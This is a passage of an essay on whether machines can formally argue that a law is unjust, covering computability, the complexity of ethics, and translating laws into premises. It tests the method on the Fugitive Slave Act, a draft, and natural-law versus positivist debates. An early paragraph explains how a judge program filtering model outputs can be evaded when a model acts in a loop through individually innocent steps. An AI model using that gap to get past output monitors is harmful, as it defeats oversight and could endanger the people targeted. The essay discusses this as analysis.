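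A general test is possible if the questions have a maximum length and the program always finishes, because a tester can then try every question. Melo and colleagues make this point but concede that such a test is hopeless in practice. There are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ strings of just forty letters.

However, the court doesn't need to inspect every possible program. Under Rice's theorem, people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one designed with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems out of parts and operations that already have proofs. In one of their designs, a second program, called a judge, examines each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. If the model and the judge always finish running, the system can never release an output that the judge rejects.

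The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and they say defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee may fail when someone runs the model in a loop, so that it acts many times in a row. For example, a machine might request a rebel's address, then a list of the people who live there, then a police van. A judge that examines one request at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

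*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) uses Turing's result to argue that machines that infer moral principles from the bottom up cannot reproduce human moral reasoning. The principle that the Andersons' program GenEth learned from driving cases is a counterexample to at least part of this argument, because a computer can apply it with a handful of comparisons and is certain to finish. Turing's result also gives people no obvious advantage over machines, since nobody has a method for telling whether an arbitrary program will stop.

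This difficulty matters less than it seems to when a machine argues against a law, because the critic has to verify the argument, not the machine. A proof assistant can check a proof whether or not anyone trusts its author. Even Contrary could produce a valid proof that the Hostage Decree is unjust. The difficulty is much more serious when a machine gives orders to the police, because a fault could put people in prison before anyone noticed it.

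### How long the calculation takes

A computer can solve some problems in principle but not in any reasonable time. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) asks how many moral problems are like this, and introduces the subject with the example of a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but disgusting together, so a person who wants the best possible salad has to consider combinations of ingredients.

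Emergency measures can interact in the same way. A reward for information and a search with warrants may each help to catch a rebel. Together, they may bring in so many false tips that the police search the wrong houses. Stenseke's arithmetic carries over directly. Thirty measures make 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, possible packages, and assessing one a second would take about 34 years. A computer that assessed a billion a second could deal with fifty measures in 13 days, but sixty would take it about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 *billion* years for sixty, which is a slip.)

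Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Stenseke examines problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and finds that most of them are intractable. The difficulties include planning a series of actions, working out what causes what, predicting how other people will respond, and learning from examples. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

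Results like these often depend on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Stenseke uses it to explain why there is no efficient way to make the best salad. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This held that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially, roughly doubling each time the puzzle grows by some fixed amount. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The refutation leaves P ≠ NP open, so conclusions that rest only on P ≠ NP are unaffected.

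The refutation does undermine the habit, also found in Stenseke's introduction, of treating "intractable" and "exponential" as the same thing. A running time of 2^√*n*, for example, eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*, but for a problem of size 900 it comes to 2³⁰ steps, compared with 2⁹⁰⁰ for a running time of 2^*n*. The salad argument depends on neither conjecture. If the taste of one combination reveals nothing about any other, the best salad could always be the one that nobody has tried. Real policies are rarely that unpredictable, and a machine can exploit the patterns in them.

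The amount of calculation required is a strong objection to a machine that must always find the best action. People can't always find it either, and they settle for something good enough. Stenseke notes that many problems that would take too long to solve exactly can be solved approximately in a reasonable time, with an answer within a known distance of the best one.

Criticizing a law is usually easier than defending it. To apply the axiom against punishing people for what someone else did, the machine only has to examine the decree. If a minister claims that only taking hostages will keep order, the minister has to rule out all billion alternative packages of measures, while the critic needs to find just one that would work.

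### Turning a law into premises

Machines are now very good at deriving theorems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI newsletter, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because Lean checks every step, readers only have to confirm that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis, which they can do because mathematicians agree exactly on what its terms mean.

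By contrast, the proof against the Hostage Decree takes a single step, and the hard part is confirming that the premises describe the law. Suppose the decree reads, "When a rebel escapes, the police shall detain the members of his household until he surrenders." The machine has to decide whether this amounts to punishing people for what someone else did.

| Words in the decree | The critic's reading | The government's reading |
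|---|---|---|
| "When a rebel escapes" | The household suffers for his escape | The household suffers for failing to report him |
| "detain" | Punish, as a prison sentence does | Confine for public safety, as a quarantine does |
| "members of his household" | Everyone who lives with him | Everyone who lives with him and knew his plans |

The decree is unjust by the critic's axiom if the machine adopts his readings. If it adopts the government's reading of "detain", the axiom doesn't apply. Lean would accept either version, because it checks whether a formula is well formed and whether each step follows, but not whether the formula means the same as the decree. The machine could therefore produce a valid proof about a formula that misrepresents the decree.

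The risk of mistranslation grows with the length of the law. Suppose a machine translates each clause correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it translates all twenty clauses of a statute correctly is about 36 per cent. A mistake can also make the premises contradict each other, so before relying on any proof, the critic should have the machine search for a model, which is an interpretation that makes all the premises true.

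Even careful translators will disagree about what moral words mean. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property, and how likely a harm must be before it counts. Every action could possibly hurt someone, so a machine that counted every possible harm would never do anything. Fox also cites Bertrand Russell's remark that people don't realise how vague everything is until they try to make it precise, and that the precise version is far from what they meant.

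Philosophy Now's *Mathematics Morality and Machines* describes judgement as the ability to see similarities and differences "where these are not obvious". Someone who must choose between keeping a friend's secret and telling somebody else the truth has to compare situations that are alike in some ways and different in others. The translator of the decree must make a similar comparison. Detaining the rebel's sister is like quarantine in that she need not have done anything wrong, but she is no danger to anyone, and her release depends on what her brother does. The critic's axioms don't determine whether the similarity or the differences matter more.

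Uzan raises this problem too, and it is a better objection than the one from Gödel. He writes that moral judgement draws on intuition, historical awareness and context, "qualities that resist formalisation". A reader who knows that the Nazi police called imprisonment without trial "protective custody" will be suspicious when a government says it is detaining people for public safety. A machine that translated the decree word by word would miss the parallel.

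But courts make such translations every day. The lawyers on each side describe the same events in different legal terms, and a judge chooses between the descriptions and gives reasons. A critic can use similar safeguards, such as having several people or machines translate the decree independently and compare results. Someone who has never seen the decree can turn the formal premises back into ordinary language, so that others can check them against the original. The critic can also test the premises on cases where people agree on the answer. For example, a definition of punishment that includes quarantine for measles is probably wrong. These checks should catch careless mistakes, but they won't settle an honest dispute about what punishment is.

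They also won't catch false evidence. Some premises concern facts that the government knows best. If the police falsely record that the sister hid her brother, a machine that relies on their file will conclude that they are punishing her for something she did herself.

The critic can sometimes avoid a disputed word by choosing another axiom, such as "It is unjust to confine one person in order to put pressure on another." The words "until he surrenders" show that the decree does this, whether or not detention counts as punishment. The government must now attack the axiom, perhaps by pointing out that it would also make it unjust for an army to hold captured soldiers to exchange for its own. The critic may then have to add an exception for prisoners of war and give a moral reason why it does not extend to the rebel's sister, such as that the soldiers were fighting and she was not.

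## Arguing that a particular law is unjust

Unlike the imaginary Hostage Decree, the Fugitive Slave Act had real defenders. President Millard Fillmore signed it on 18 September 1850, as part of a compromise meant to hold the slave and free states together. It helped slaveholders recover people who had escaped to the North. Hardly anyone defends it today, so it is a fair test of the method. If a critic cannot build a clear argument against this law, the method is unlikely to help with a law that people still dispute.

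### What the Act ordered

Lee (2023), in *Ten Dollar Judges*, goes through the Act section by section. These were its main provisions:

- Federal marshals had to carry out every arrest warrant under the Act, and faced a fine of up to $1,000 if they refused.
- Court officials called commissioners could summon bystanders to help, and every citizen had a legal duty to "aid and assist" in enforcing the law.
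- The captured person could not testify or cross-examine witnesses, and had no right to a jury or an appeal. A sealed certificate from a court in the claimant's home state was enough to prove that the captive was his slave.
- Anyone who hid a fugitive or helped one escape faced a $1,000 fine and up to six months in prison, and could also owe the claimant $1,000 for each fugitive lost.
- A commissioner earned $10 for sending a captive back and $5 for releasing one.

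The Act never uses the word "slave". It concerns fugitives from "service or labor", so a machine that translated it word by word might mistake it for a law about employees who break their contracts. Somebody would have to tell the machine that the service was unpaid, lasted for life, and began without the worker's agreement.

### The argument line by line

Suppose Ruth has escaped from a Virginia plantation and works as a seamstress in Boston. Her former owner gets a warrant for her arrest. In the table, a moral premise is about what people ought to do or have a right to, a factual premise is about what the world is like, and an interpretive premise is about what words mean.

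| Line | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. | Moral |
| 2 | Ruth is an agent. | Factual |
| 3 | The Act orders marshals to take away Ruth's freedom. | Interpretive |
| 4 | No stronger right of another agent requires this. | Moral |
| 5 | Taking away what an agent has a right to, when no stronger right of another agent requires it, violates that right. | Interpretive |
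| 6 | Therefore the Act orders marshals to do something that violates Ruth's rights. | Conclusion |

Lines 1 and 2 imply that Ruth has a right to freedom. By lines 4 and 5, taking her freedom away would violate that right, and by line 3, the Act orders marshals to take it away. The argument is valid in ordinary logic and needs no operator for "ought", so Chisholm's puzzle about broken duties doesn't arise. The conclusion is worded cautiously because Congress may not have thought of the order as a violation, just as a man who orders workers to demolish a house may not know that it belongs to someone else.

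Line 1 is the central right in the PGC. The formal proof of the PGC depends on a disputed step from "good" to "ought", so the critic does better to present line 1 as an axiom.

Line 3 needs some care because the Act only *permits* the owner to take Ruth back to Virginia, but *orders* marshals to arrest her and bystanders to help. The definition of a right that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use covers all of them, because under it nobody ought to interfere with her freedom.

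To call the Act unjust, the critic needs one more moral premise, that a law is unjust if it orders people to violate someone's rights. Few of the Act's defenders would have objected to this premise, but they denied that the Act violated any rights.

### Denying that Ruth has rights

Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom after his master had taken him to live in Illinois, where slavery was illegal, and then in a free territory. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney's opinion, which appears in Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, held that nobody descended from Africans brought to America as slaves could be a citizen. Taney wrote that at the country's founding white people had regarded Black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He added that this view had been "an axiom in morals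 as well as in politics" that nobody thought of disputing, a claim that can be true only if the enslaved people themselves are not counted.

The Declaration of Independence was an obstacle for Taney, because it calls it self-evident that all men are created equal. He admitted that these words would seem to cover the whole human family. His argument that they did not runs roughly as follows:

1. If "all men" had included Black people, the founders' conduct would have been flagrantly inconsistent with their principles.
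2. The founders were great men, incapable of asserting principles inconsistent with their conduct.
3. Therefore "all men" did not include Black people.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is hard to believe about any group of politicians. When a person's conduct conflicts with his principles, Gensler's rule requires him only to change one or the other, and Taney resolved the conflict by narrowing the principle.

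The dissenting justices disputed his account of history. Benjamin Curtis pointed out that Black men could vote in five of the thirteen original states when the Constitution was adopted, so they were among the people who established it. In 1778, South Carolina's delegates had proposed limiting the privileges of citizenship to *white* free inhabitants. Two states voted for the change and eight against, with one divided. If everyone had already understood that "free inhabitants" excluded Black people, the delegates would have had little reason to propose adding "white".

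Completely refuting Taney's history would still not have made him consider Ruth's argument. He wrote that the justice or injustice of these laws was not the court's business, and that its duty was to read the Constitution as its framers had understood it. A critic therefore has to know whether his audience thinks it may consider justice at all, which is a separate question from whether an unjust law is still law.

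A defender could also deny line 2 and claim that Ruth is not an agent. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered this claim in an 1852 speech, *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July*. He said slaveholders already conceded that the slave was a man, because they made criminal laws for him, as nobody does for cattle, and punished him for disobeying. In Virginia, a Black man could be put to death for seventy-two crimes, and a white man for only two of them. The Fugitive Slave Act supports the same reply, because it barred alleged fugitives from testifying, which would have been unnecessary if they had nothing to say.

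This argument is strong because it uses the opponent's own laws as evidence, but it doesn't force him to accept the conclusion. He can admit that Ruth is an agent and deny line 1 by saying that only some agents have rights. The exchange also gives a precedent for Kornai's worry that a machine might accept the PGC but fail to recognise human beings as agents, though slaveholders did recognise agency when they wanted to punish someone.

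### Property and peace

Other defenders could accept that Ruth has rights but deny line 4 by claiming that somebody else's right is stronger. Taney held that the Constitution "distinctly and expressly affirmed" a right of property in slaves. When rights conflict, Gewirth's criterion gives priority to whatever an agent needs more in order to act. Ruth needs her freedom for everything she does, whereas her owner can act without owning her. So even if his right existed, it would be weaker than hers.

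Curtis gave a reason to doubt that it did when he called slavery "contrary to natural right" and wrote that only local law creates it. If so, a defender who cites the owner's property right is using one law to defend another against a moral objection. A critic who thinks the Act is unjust will also think the law that made Ruth property is unjust.

If the owner is poor and will go hungry without Ruth's labour, his need for food is as basic as her need for freedom. But meeting it doesn't *require* her return, since he could work or the government could feed him. Because line 4 says "requires", the defender must show that nothing less than Ruth's freedom is enough.

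The appeal to peace is more serious, and it influenced Abraham Lincoln. In *Abraham Lincoln to Joshua F. Speed, 24 August 1855*, he told a slaveholding friend that he hated to see fugitives hunted down, "but I bite my lip and keep quiet". He acknowledged an obligation under the Constitution, which required states to return fugitives, and wrote that Northerners were suppressing their feelings out of loyalty to the Constitution and the Union.

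One argument for returning Ruth is that the North had made a bargain and should keep it. But two parties cannot bargain away someone else's freedom, and Ruth had not agreed to this one. Another argument is that refusing to return fugitives might break up the Union and start a war. Thousands of lives would then have to be weighed against Ruth's freedom, and line 4 might be false.

That second argument relies on a prediction that did not hold up well. Lee describes shock and turmoil across the country as officials enforced the Act, and historians have written at length about the violent protests and attempted rescues. The Civil War began in 1861 anyway, although a defender can say it would have come sooner without the Act.

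It also matters who was threatening the peace. Speed told Lincoln that he would sooner see the Union dissolved than give up his legal right to his slaves. By Gewirth's Principle of the Intervening Action, slaveholders who went to war over Ruth would be responsible for the deaths, not the Bostonians who sheltered her. A defender could reply that the Bostonians wrongly made the war possible, but he would first have to show that sheltering Ruth was wrong.

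### Lincoln's reversal and Lincoln's axioms

Lincoln tried out a more direct argument in an undated fragment, *Notes Regarding Slavery*, which editors tentatively place in 1854. If A can prove that he may enslave B, Lincoln asks, why may B not "snatch the same argument" and prove that he may enslave A? He then takes three possible grounds in turn:

- If lighter skin gives the right, you are to be the slave of the first man you meet whose skin is fairer than yours.
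- If superior intellect gives it, you are to be the slave of the first man you meet who is cleverer than you.
- If it is enough that slavery serves your interest, anyone whose interest it serves may enslave you.

The first two grounds have the form "whoever has more of X may enslave whoever has less". Whatever X is, the rule exposes everybody to slavery except those with the most X. The appeal to interest fails more directly, because it could give two men each the right to enslave the other.

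The reversal doesn't work against a rule that divides people into two fixed groups. Taney's excluded class was the descendants of Africans whom traders had imported and sold as slaves. No white slaveholder belonged to that class, so he could apply the rule to himself without risk. The critic then has to ask why ancestry should matter. If the slaveholder answers that it goes with lower intellect, Lincoln's argument about intellect applies. Setting a fixed pass mark for intellect doesn't help him, because any mark high enough to exclude Douglass would also exclude a great many slaveholders. If he offers no reason, his rule is consistent but arbitrary, like the code that permits enslaving anyone born north of the river.

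Lincoln knew that proof has this limit. In April 1859 he wrote to Henry Pierce and others to decline an invitation to a festival in honour of Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration of Independence. In the letter, printed in the *Collected Works of Abraham Lincoln. Volume 3* (1953), he said that one could expect to convince any sane child of Euclid's simpler propositions, but would fail utterly with someone who denied "the definitions and axioms". He continued, "The principles of Jefferson are the definitions and axioms of free society."

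Lincoln listed three ways people were rejecting these principles: some called them "glittering generalities", some called them "self evident lies", and others said they applied only to "superior races". He thought these expressions had the same object and effect, but they differ logically, and a critic of a law needs a different answer to each. If someone says the principles are too vague to imply anything, the critic can write out lines 1 to 5. Someone who limits them to superior races has to say what makes a race superior, and the critic can then use Lincoln's reversal. But someone who says the principles are false has rejected the axiom, so no derivation from it will persuade him.

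Lincoln responded by warning people what would follow if they abandoned the axiom. "He who would be no slave, must consent to have no slave", he told Pierce. He had written to Speed that the nation now read "all men are created equal" with an exception for Black people, and that the Know-Nothings, a party hostile to immigrants, would add foreigners and Catholics. The warning gives a Catholic who cares nothing for Ruth a reason to refuse the first exception, but a Protestant planter from an old Virginia family had less to fear from later ones.

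In *Fragment on Slavery II*, Lincoln went further and treated the wrong of slavery as self-evident. He claimed that even the most degraded slave constantly knows he is wronged, and that people mistake this only "in a plainly selfish way". If he was right about their motives, their disagreement counts for little under Sidgwick's test, but a proof from axioms would not include evidence about motives.

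### An argument for people who tolerated slavery

A critic in 1850 could also have chosen premises that did not condemn slavery. Many Northerners thought that slavery in Virginia was none of their business, but cared about what happened to free people in their own towns. For them the argument might run:

1. A free person has a right not to be enslaved by mistake. (Moral)
2. A law violates this right if it lets officials hand over a free person without hearing her side. (Moral)
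3. The Act lets officials hand over anyone a claimant accuses without hearing her side. (Interpretive)
4. Claimants accuse some free people. (Factual)
5. Therefore the Act violates the rights of some free people.

The factual premise was true. Wingert's *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* recounts how a Missouri slaveholder, Pleasant Ellington, went to Indianapolis in 1853 to claim John Freeman. Ellington insisted that Freeman was Sam, who had escaped from him in 1836. Freeman went free after his lawyers found witnesses who had known him as a free man in Georgia. The commissioner had given the lawyers time to look for witnesses, which the Act did not require.

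James Mason and John Berrien, two of the senators who shaped the Act, defended it by arguing that the hearing only established who the captive was, and that anyone wrongly returned could still seek freedom in a Southern court. Lee calls this disingenuous, since people sent back into slavery had no realistic chance of reaching a court. Supporters said the commissioner's extra $5 paid for the work of drawing up a certificate, while opponents called it a bribe. Evidence could settle these disputes, which are largely about facts, but not whether Ruth had rights.

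Because this argument uses weaker premises, more people can accept it, but it also proves less. It does not show that returning Ruth, who really had escaped from slavery, would be unjust. Congress could have met the objection by accepting the amendments that Northern senators proposed, which would have given captives a jury trial, and Ruth could still have been returned to Virginia after a fair hearing.

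### A law with rights on both sides

The argument against the Fugitive Slave Act works partly because the owner's claim is so much weaker than Ruth's. Conscription is harder. Suppose a neighbouring country invades, and the government drafts people aged 18 to 30 for a year and imprisons those who refuse. One of them is Daniel, a baker. The critic can reuse the same lines:

1. Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.
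2. Daniel is an agent.
3. The law orders officials to take away Daniel's freedom and put his life at risk.
4. No stronger right of another agent requires this.
5. Therefore, given what it means to violate a right, the law orders officials to do something that violates Daniel's rights.

Nobody is likely to deny that Daniel is an agent or that the law does this to him. But a defender of the draft can start from the same axiom. Hannah lives near the border, and the invaders may kill her if the army is too small. She is also an agent, with the same right to freedom and well-being as Daniel.

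The three criteria for conflicts of rights, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, do not settle the matter:

- **Force against aggressors.** This justifies fighting the invaders, but Daniel has attacked nobody. He would wrong Hannah by staying at home only if he had a duty to help her, and Gewirth's duty to help lapses when the helper would lose something comparable. Daniel could lose his life.
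- **What agents need most.** Life and freedom are at stake for both of them. The criterion ranks a life above a coat, but not one person's life above another's, and it gives no rate for exchanging a small risk to many soldiers for a large risk to Hannah.
- **Necessary institutions.** A state may limit freedom to uphold the institutions that protect everyone's rights, and an invaded state may not survive without a draft. This favours the government if there are too few volunteers. Somebody must still decide whether it extends to risking an innocent person's life.

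So the derivation stops at line 4. The critic could complete it by adding the axiom "Nobody may force an innocent person to risk death for others". The government could defeat it by adding "A state may share out the risks of defending everyone among those able to bear them". Each seems compatible with the axiom that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being, so a machine cannot use that axiom to choose between them. If it gave a verdict, it would be relying on an extra premise, which it should state.

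The axiom can still support arguments against particular drafts. If the government drafts Daniel to conquer a peaceful neighbour, no one's right to life requires his service, and line 4 is easy to defend. If the law lets rich people buy their way out, the critic can object that no right of theirs requires Daniel to bear their share of the danger.

### Ranking the outcomes instead

A machine could try to avoid the deadlock by asking which policy has the better results. Suppose the army's planners offer these estimates:

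| | Draft | Volunteers only |
|---|---|---|
| People forced to serve for a year | 200,000 | 0 |
| Soldiers killed | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance that the invasion succeeds | 20% | 50% |
| Civilians killed if it succeeds | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 13,000 |

The draft saves 3,000 lives on average and requires 200,000 years of forced service, so it is better if one death is worse than about 67 years of forced service. Suppose a person who dies loses fifty years of life, and a year of forced service is half as bad as losing a year of life. One death is then as bad as 100 years of forced service, so the draft is better.

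If the planners slightly underestimated the volunteers, and the invaders' chance of beating them is only 40 per cent, expected deaths without a draft fall to 11,000. The draft then saves only 1,000 lives. A death would have to be worse than 200 years of forced service to justify that, so the draft is not justified. Few people would trust a war forecast to be accurate to within ten percentage points.

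Even perfect forecasts would not settle the comparison, which also depends on how bad it is to live under occupation and whether a conscript's death counts for more than a volunteer's because the government forced him to fight. A partial ranking can allow for some disagreement about these weights. But if reasonable people judge one death to be as bad as anywhere from 50 to 250 years of forced service, neither policy is better across the whole range under either forecast.

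Somebody must also decide which consequences go into the sum. A utilitarian ranking of the Fugitive Slave Act would have to include the profits and satisfaction of slaveholders. Gewirth called his own view "deontological consequentialism", meaning that the consequences to count are the effects on people's rights. This keeps the pleasure of owning people out of the calculation by assuming a moral axiom about rights before the calculation starts. A slaveholder can reject that axiom just as he could reject line 1.

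### Finding the premise that people disagree about

People can argue about a military draft for years in terms of patriotism and tyranny without noticing that they disagree on only one line of the argument, which is whether a stronger right requires Daniel's service. Writing out the argument lets them see this. Part of their disagreement is about how many people would volunteer, which they could investigate. The rest is a moral disagreement that recruiting figures won't settle.

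A machine could do much of this work:

1. Remove each premise in turn and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument doesn't need that premise. (This test would have shown that the Isabelle proof of the PGC never uses the assumption that the agent acts.)
2. For each premise that the opponent denies, search his laws and public statements for something that commits him to it, as Douglass did with Virginia's criminal code.
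3. List the premises for which the search finds nothing, and say whether each is moral, factual or interpretive.

Unstated premises are harder to spot. A proof assistant is especially useful for finding them because it rejects any step that relies on one. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found the missing premises in Gewirth's argument this way, forty years after he published it.

Exposing a premise does not make anyone give it up. In his 1861 *Cornerstone Speech*, reproduced by Teaching American History, Confederate vice president Alexander Stephens accepted the abolitionists' logic. "If their premises were correct, their conclusions would be logical and just", he said. But he denied their premise that Black people were equal to white people, and compared the abolitionists to the insane, who he said often reason correctly from false beliefs. Stephens could say this openly because he was speaking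 for a government founded on slavery. A Northern congressman who had voted for the Act to keep the peace, while telling his constituents he disliked slavery, would have found it much harder to publicly deny that Ruth had any rights.

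## What follows if a law is unjust, and what a machine may do about it

An official who accepts that the Hostage Decree is unjust still has to decide what to do about it. People often run together four conclusions, each of which needs its own premise:

| Conclusion | Premise it needs | Someone who might reject the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The decree is unjust | It is unjust to punish people for what someone else did | A minister who thinks an emergency excuses it |
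| The decree is not law | A rule that is unjust enough is not law | A lawyer who asks only whether parliament passed it |
| Nobody has a duty to obey it | People have a duty to comply with a rule only if it is law | A father who complies to protect his children |
| A machine should refuse to apply it | A machine should not apply a rule that nobody has a duty to obey, and can tell which rules those are | An engineer who doubts the machine's judgement |

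A person can accept the last conclusion without the second. For example, a judge may think that the decree is law and still resign rather than apply it. Someone who has no duty to obey a law doesn't therefore have a duty to disobey it, and may still choose to obey.

### Whether an unjust rule is law

Lawyers call a rule legally valid when it has the status of law, which is unrelated to the validity of an argument. Murphy (2014) explains in *What Makes Law* that everyone thinks facts, such as the wording of a statute, help determine what the law is, and that the main dispute is whether moral considerations do too. Natural law theory holds that they do, at least partly. Legal positivism holds that a rule's status as law depends on social facts, such as who made it and how, and not on its merit.

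The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas thought a law could be unjust because the ruler made it for his own profit or glory, had no authority to make it, or used it to distribute burdens unfairly. He called such laws acts of violence rather than laws, and cited Augustine's remark that an unjust law seems to be no law at all. He thought they did not bind conscience, except perhaps when disobedience would cause scandal or disorder.

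Dyzenhaus (2022) points out in *Dworkin and Unjust Law* that this is a puzzle for natural lawyers, because they agree that social facts are among the most important things that determine what the law is. If parliament passed the decree, the courts apply it and the police enforce it, it looks very much like law.

The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, whom the Nazis had dismissed from his professorship, argued in 1946 that judges should normally apply even an unjust statute, because people need to know what the law requires. But he held that a statute must yield to justice when the conflict between them becomes intolerable, and that a statute whose makers deliberately betrayed equality was never law.

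West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used Radbruch's formula in 1968, when it held that a 1941 decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their citizenship had been void from the start. After reunification, courts tried East German border guards who had shot people escaping to the West. The guards argued that East German law had permitted the shootings. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice rejected this defence, citing Radbruch and using human rights treaties to define the formula's term "intolerable" more precisely.

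The best-known dispute about the formula was between the English positivist H. L. A. Hart and the American Lon Fuller, in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. It concerned a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband and reported him for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave from the army in 1944. A military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him back to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty.

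Hart understood the court to have held that the Nazi statute was not law. He thought it would have been more honest to leave the woman unpunished or to pass a retrospective law against what she had done. In his view, punishing someone under a law that did not exist when she acted is an evil, and declaring the old statute void hides it. Fuller replied that law has an "inner morality", which requires rules to be public, clear and not retrospective, and officials to follow them. He thought the Nazis had violated these requirements so badly that much of what they enforced did not deserve to be called law. But Fuller would also have preferred a retrospective statute, to mark a clean break with the past.

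It later emerged that both men had relied on a mistaken report of the case. The court had not declared the statute void. It had pointed out that the statute did not require the woman to report her husband. She could therefore be guilty even if the statute was law.

### Making legality depend on the PGC

Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's chief defender, and the legal scholar Roger Brownsword drew a theory of law from the PGC in *Law as a Moral Judgment*, first published in 1986. Capps and Pattinson, in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*, describe the view as treating the PGC as the supreme principle of legality. In outline, the argument runs:

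1. Law is the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to rules (a phrase of Fuller's).
2. Such rules tell agents what to do, so they are part of practical reasoning.
3. Every agent must accept the PGC as the supreme principle of practical reasoning.
4. So nobody can consistently claim a right to enforce a rule that violates the PGC.
5. A rule is legally valid only if there is a moral right to enforce it.
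6. So a rule that violates the PGC is not law.

*The Practical Difference between Natural-Law Theory and Legal Positivism* (Beyleveld and Brownsword, 1985) gives three conditions for a rule in force to be fully valid. The rule must not be immoral, officials must administer it in a morally legitimate way, and it must come from a morally legitimate source. A rule need not be morally required in itself to be valid. For example, driving on the left is not a moral duty in itself, but a legitimate government can make it one.

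The Hostage Decree fails the first condition no matter who passed it. On this theory, "unjust law" is close to a contradiction, and Beyleveld and Brownsword write that they would not consciously use the phrase. They differ here from John Finnis, another modern natural lawyer, who says the tradition grants unjust rules legal validity by calling them unjust *laws*.

Positivists have long complained that such a theory must make people either anarchists or reactionaries. The charge of anarchism assumes that nobody has a duty to comply with a rule that is not law. Beyleveld and Brownsword reply that this is a logical mistake. Even if people ought to obey a rule when it is law, it does not follow that they may ignore it when it is not. Similarly, the fact that a street is wet when it rains does not mean that it is dry whenever it is not raining.

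They give an example very like the Hostage Decree. A regime announces that it will execute the families of all men with long hair. The rule is not law, nobody has a right to enforce it, and a man normally has a right to wear his hair as he likes. But he ought to cut it, because his family's right to life is more important. He owes this duty to his family, and the regime gains no right from it.

In the same way, a usurper's ban on murder is not law, but people must still not murder. Beyleveld and Brownsword also accept that nobody has a moral right to enforce such a rule, which seems to imply that a policeman under a dictatorship may not arrest a murderer. They could reply that his right to stop the murderer comes directly from the PGC, as anyone's would.

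Some laws are neither plainly moral nor plainly immoral. One example is the law that drafts Daniel, the baker, to resist an invasion, which the axiom that all agents have rights did not settle. Beyleveld and Brownsword offer two ways of handling such laws. If the government seems to be acting in good faith, people can suspend judgement on whether the rule is law and presume for the time being that it is. They can also have a duty to comply whether or not the rule is law. Reasonable people would accept that somebody has to decide hard questions, so they are bound by a decision made in good faith, provided that debate remains open. Beyleveld adds that the PGC allows some questions to be settled by procedures such as a majority vote, a judge's ruling or even a coin toss.

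On this account, Daniel may have to serve even if the draft is unjust and therefore not law. This makes the theory much less revolutionary than its critics feared, and less useful to Daniel.

### The positivist reply

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart grants that a legal system may in some sense have to conform to morality, but denies that the tests for whether a particular rule is law must therefore refer to morality or justice. He argues that, in practice, calling bad laws "law" keeps criticism of them clear. People who are used to the idea that a law can be wicked are more likely to remember that there is "something outside the official system" by which they must decide whether to obey. Hart also thought natural law theory combined questions that may have different answers: whether a rule is law, whether to obey it, whether to submit to punishment under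 it, and whether to punish those who enforced it.

Beyleveld and Brownsword answer that their theory can keep all these questions separate, as the example about long hair shows. They add that Hart's claim about what people are likely to remember needs an account of how ideas about law influence conduct, which neither side had supplied. The same objection applies to Radbruch, who blamed positivism for leaving German lawyers defenceless against Nazi statutes. In 1968 the legal historian Bernd Rüthers documented how judges had freely reinterpreted old statutes to suit Nazi ideology, which a strict positivist would be unlikely to do.

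Positivists and natural lawyers may be arguing only about a word if each side can translate the other's vocabulary. A natural lawyer would use "an immoral rule that claims to be law" for what a positivist calls "an immoral law". Beyleveld and Brownsword deny that the dispute is only verbal, because they think moral concepts help to make social facts what they are. Merely watching one man kill another does not reveal whether it is a murder or an execution, and a purely physical description cannot distinguish a cricket match from a rain-making ceremony.

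These examples show that people need concepts to identify social facts, but not that those concepts must be moral. An anthropologist can recognise a rain-making ceremony without believing that it makes rain. A lawyer can tell a family what the Hostage Decree requires of them without believing that anyone has a right to enforce it. Beyleveld and Brownsword's stronger argument rests on the PGC and depends on the disputed step from what an agent needs to what others owe him.

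Beyleveld's argument for people who already accept human rights avoids that step. If it works, judges and legislators must interpret human rights treaties consistently with the PGC. A critic could use this in court without first winning the dispute about the word "law".

### Whether people must obey

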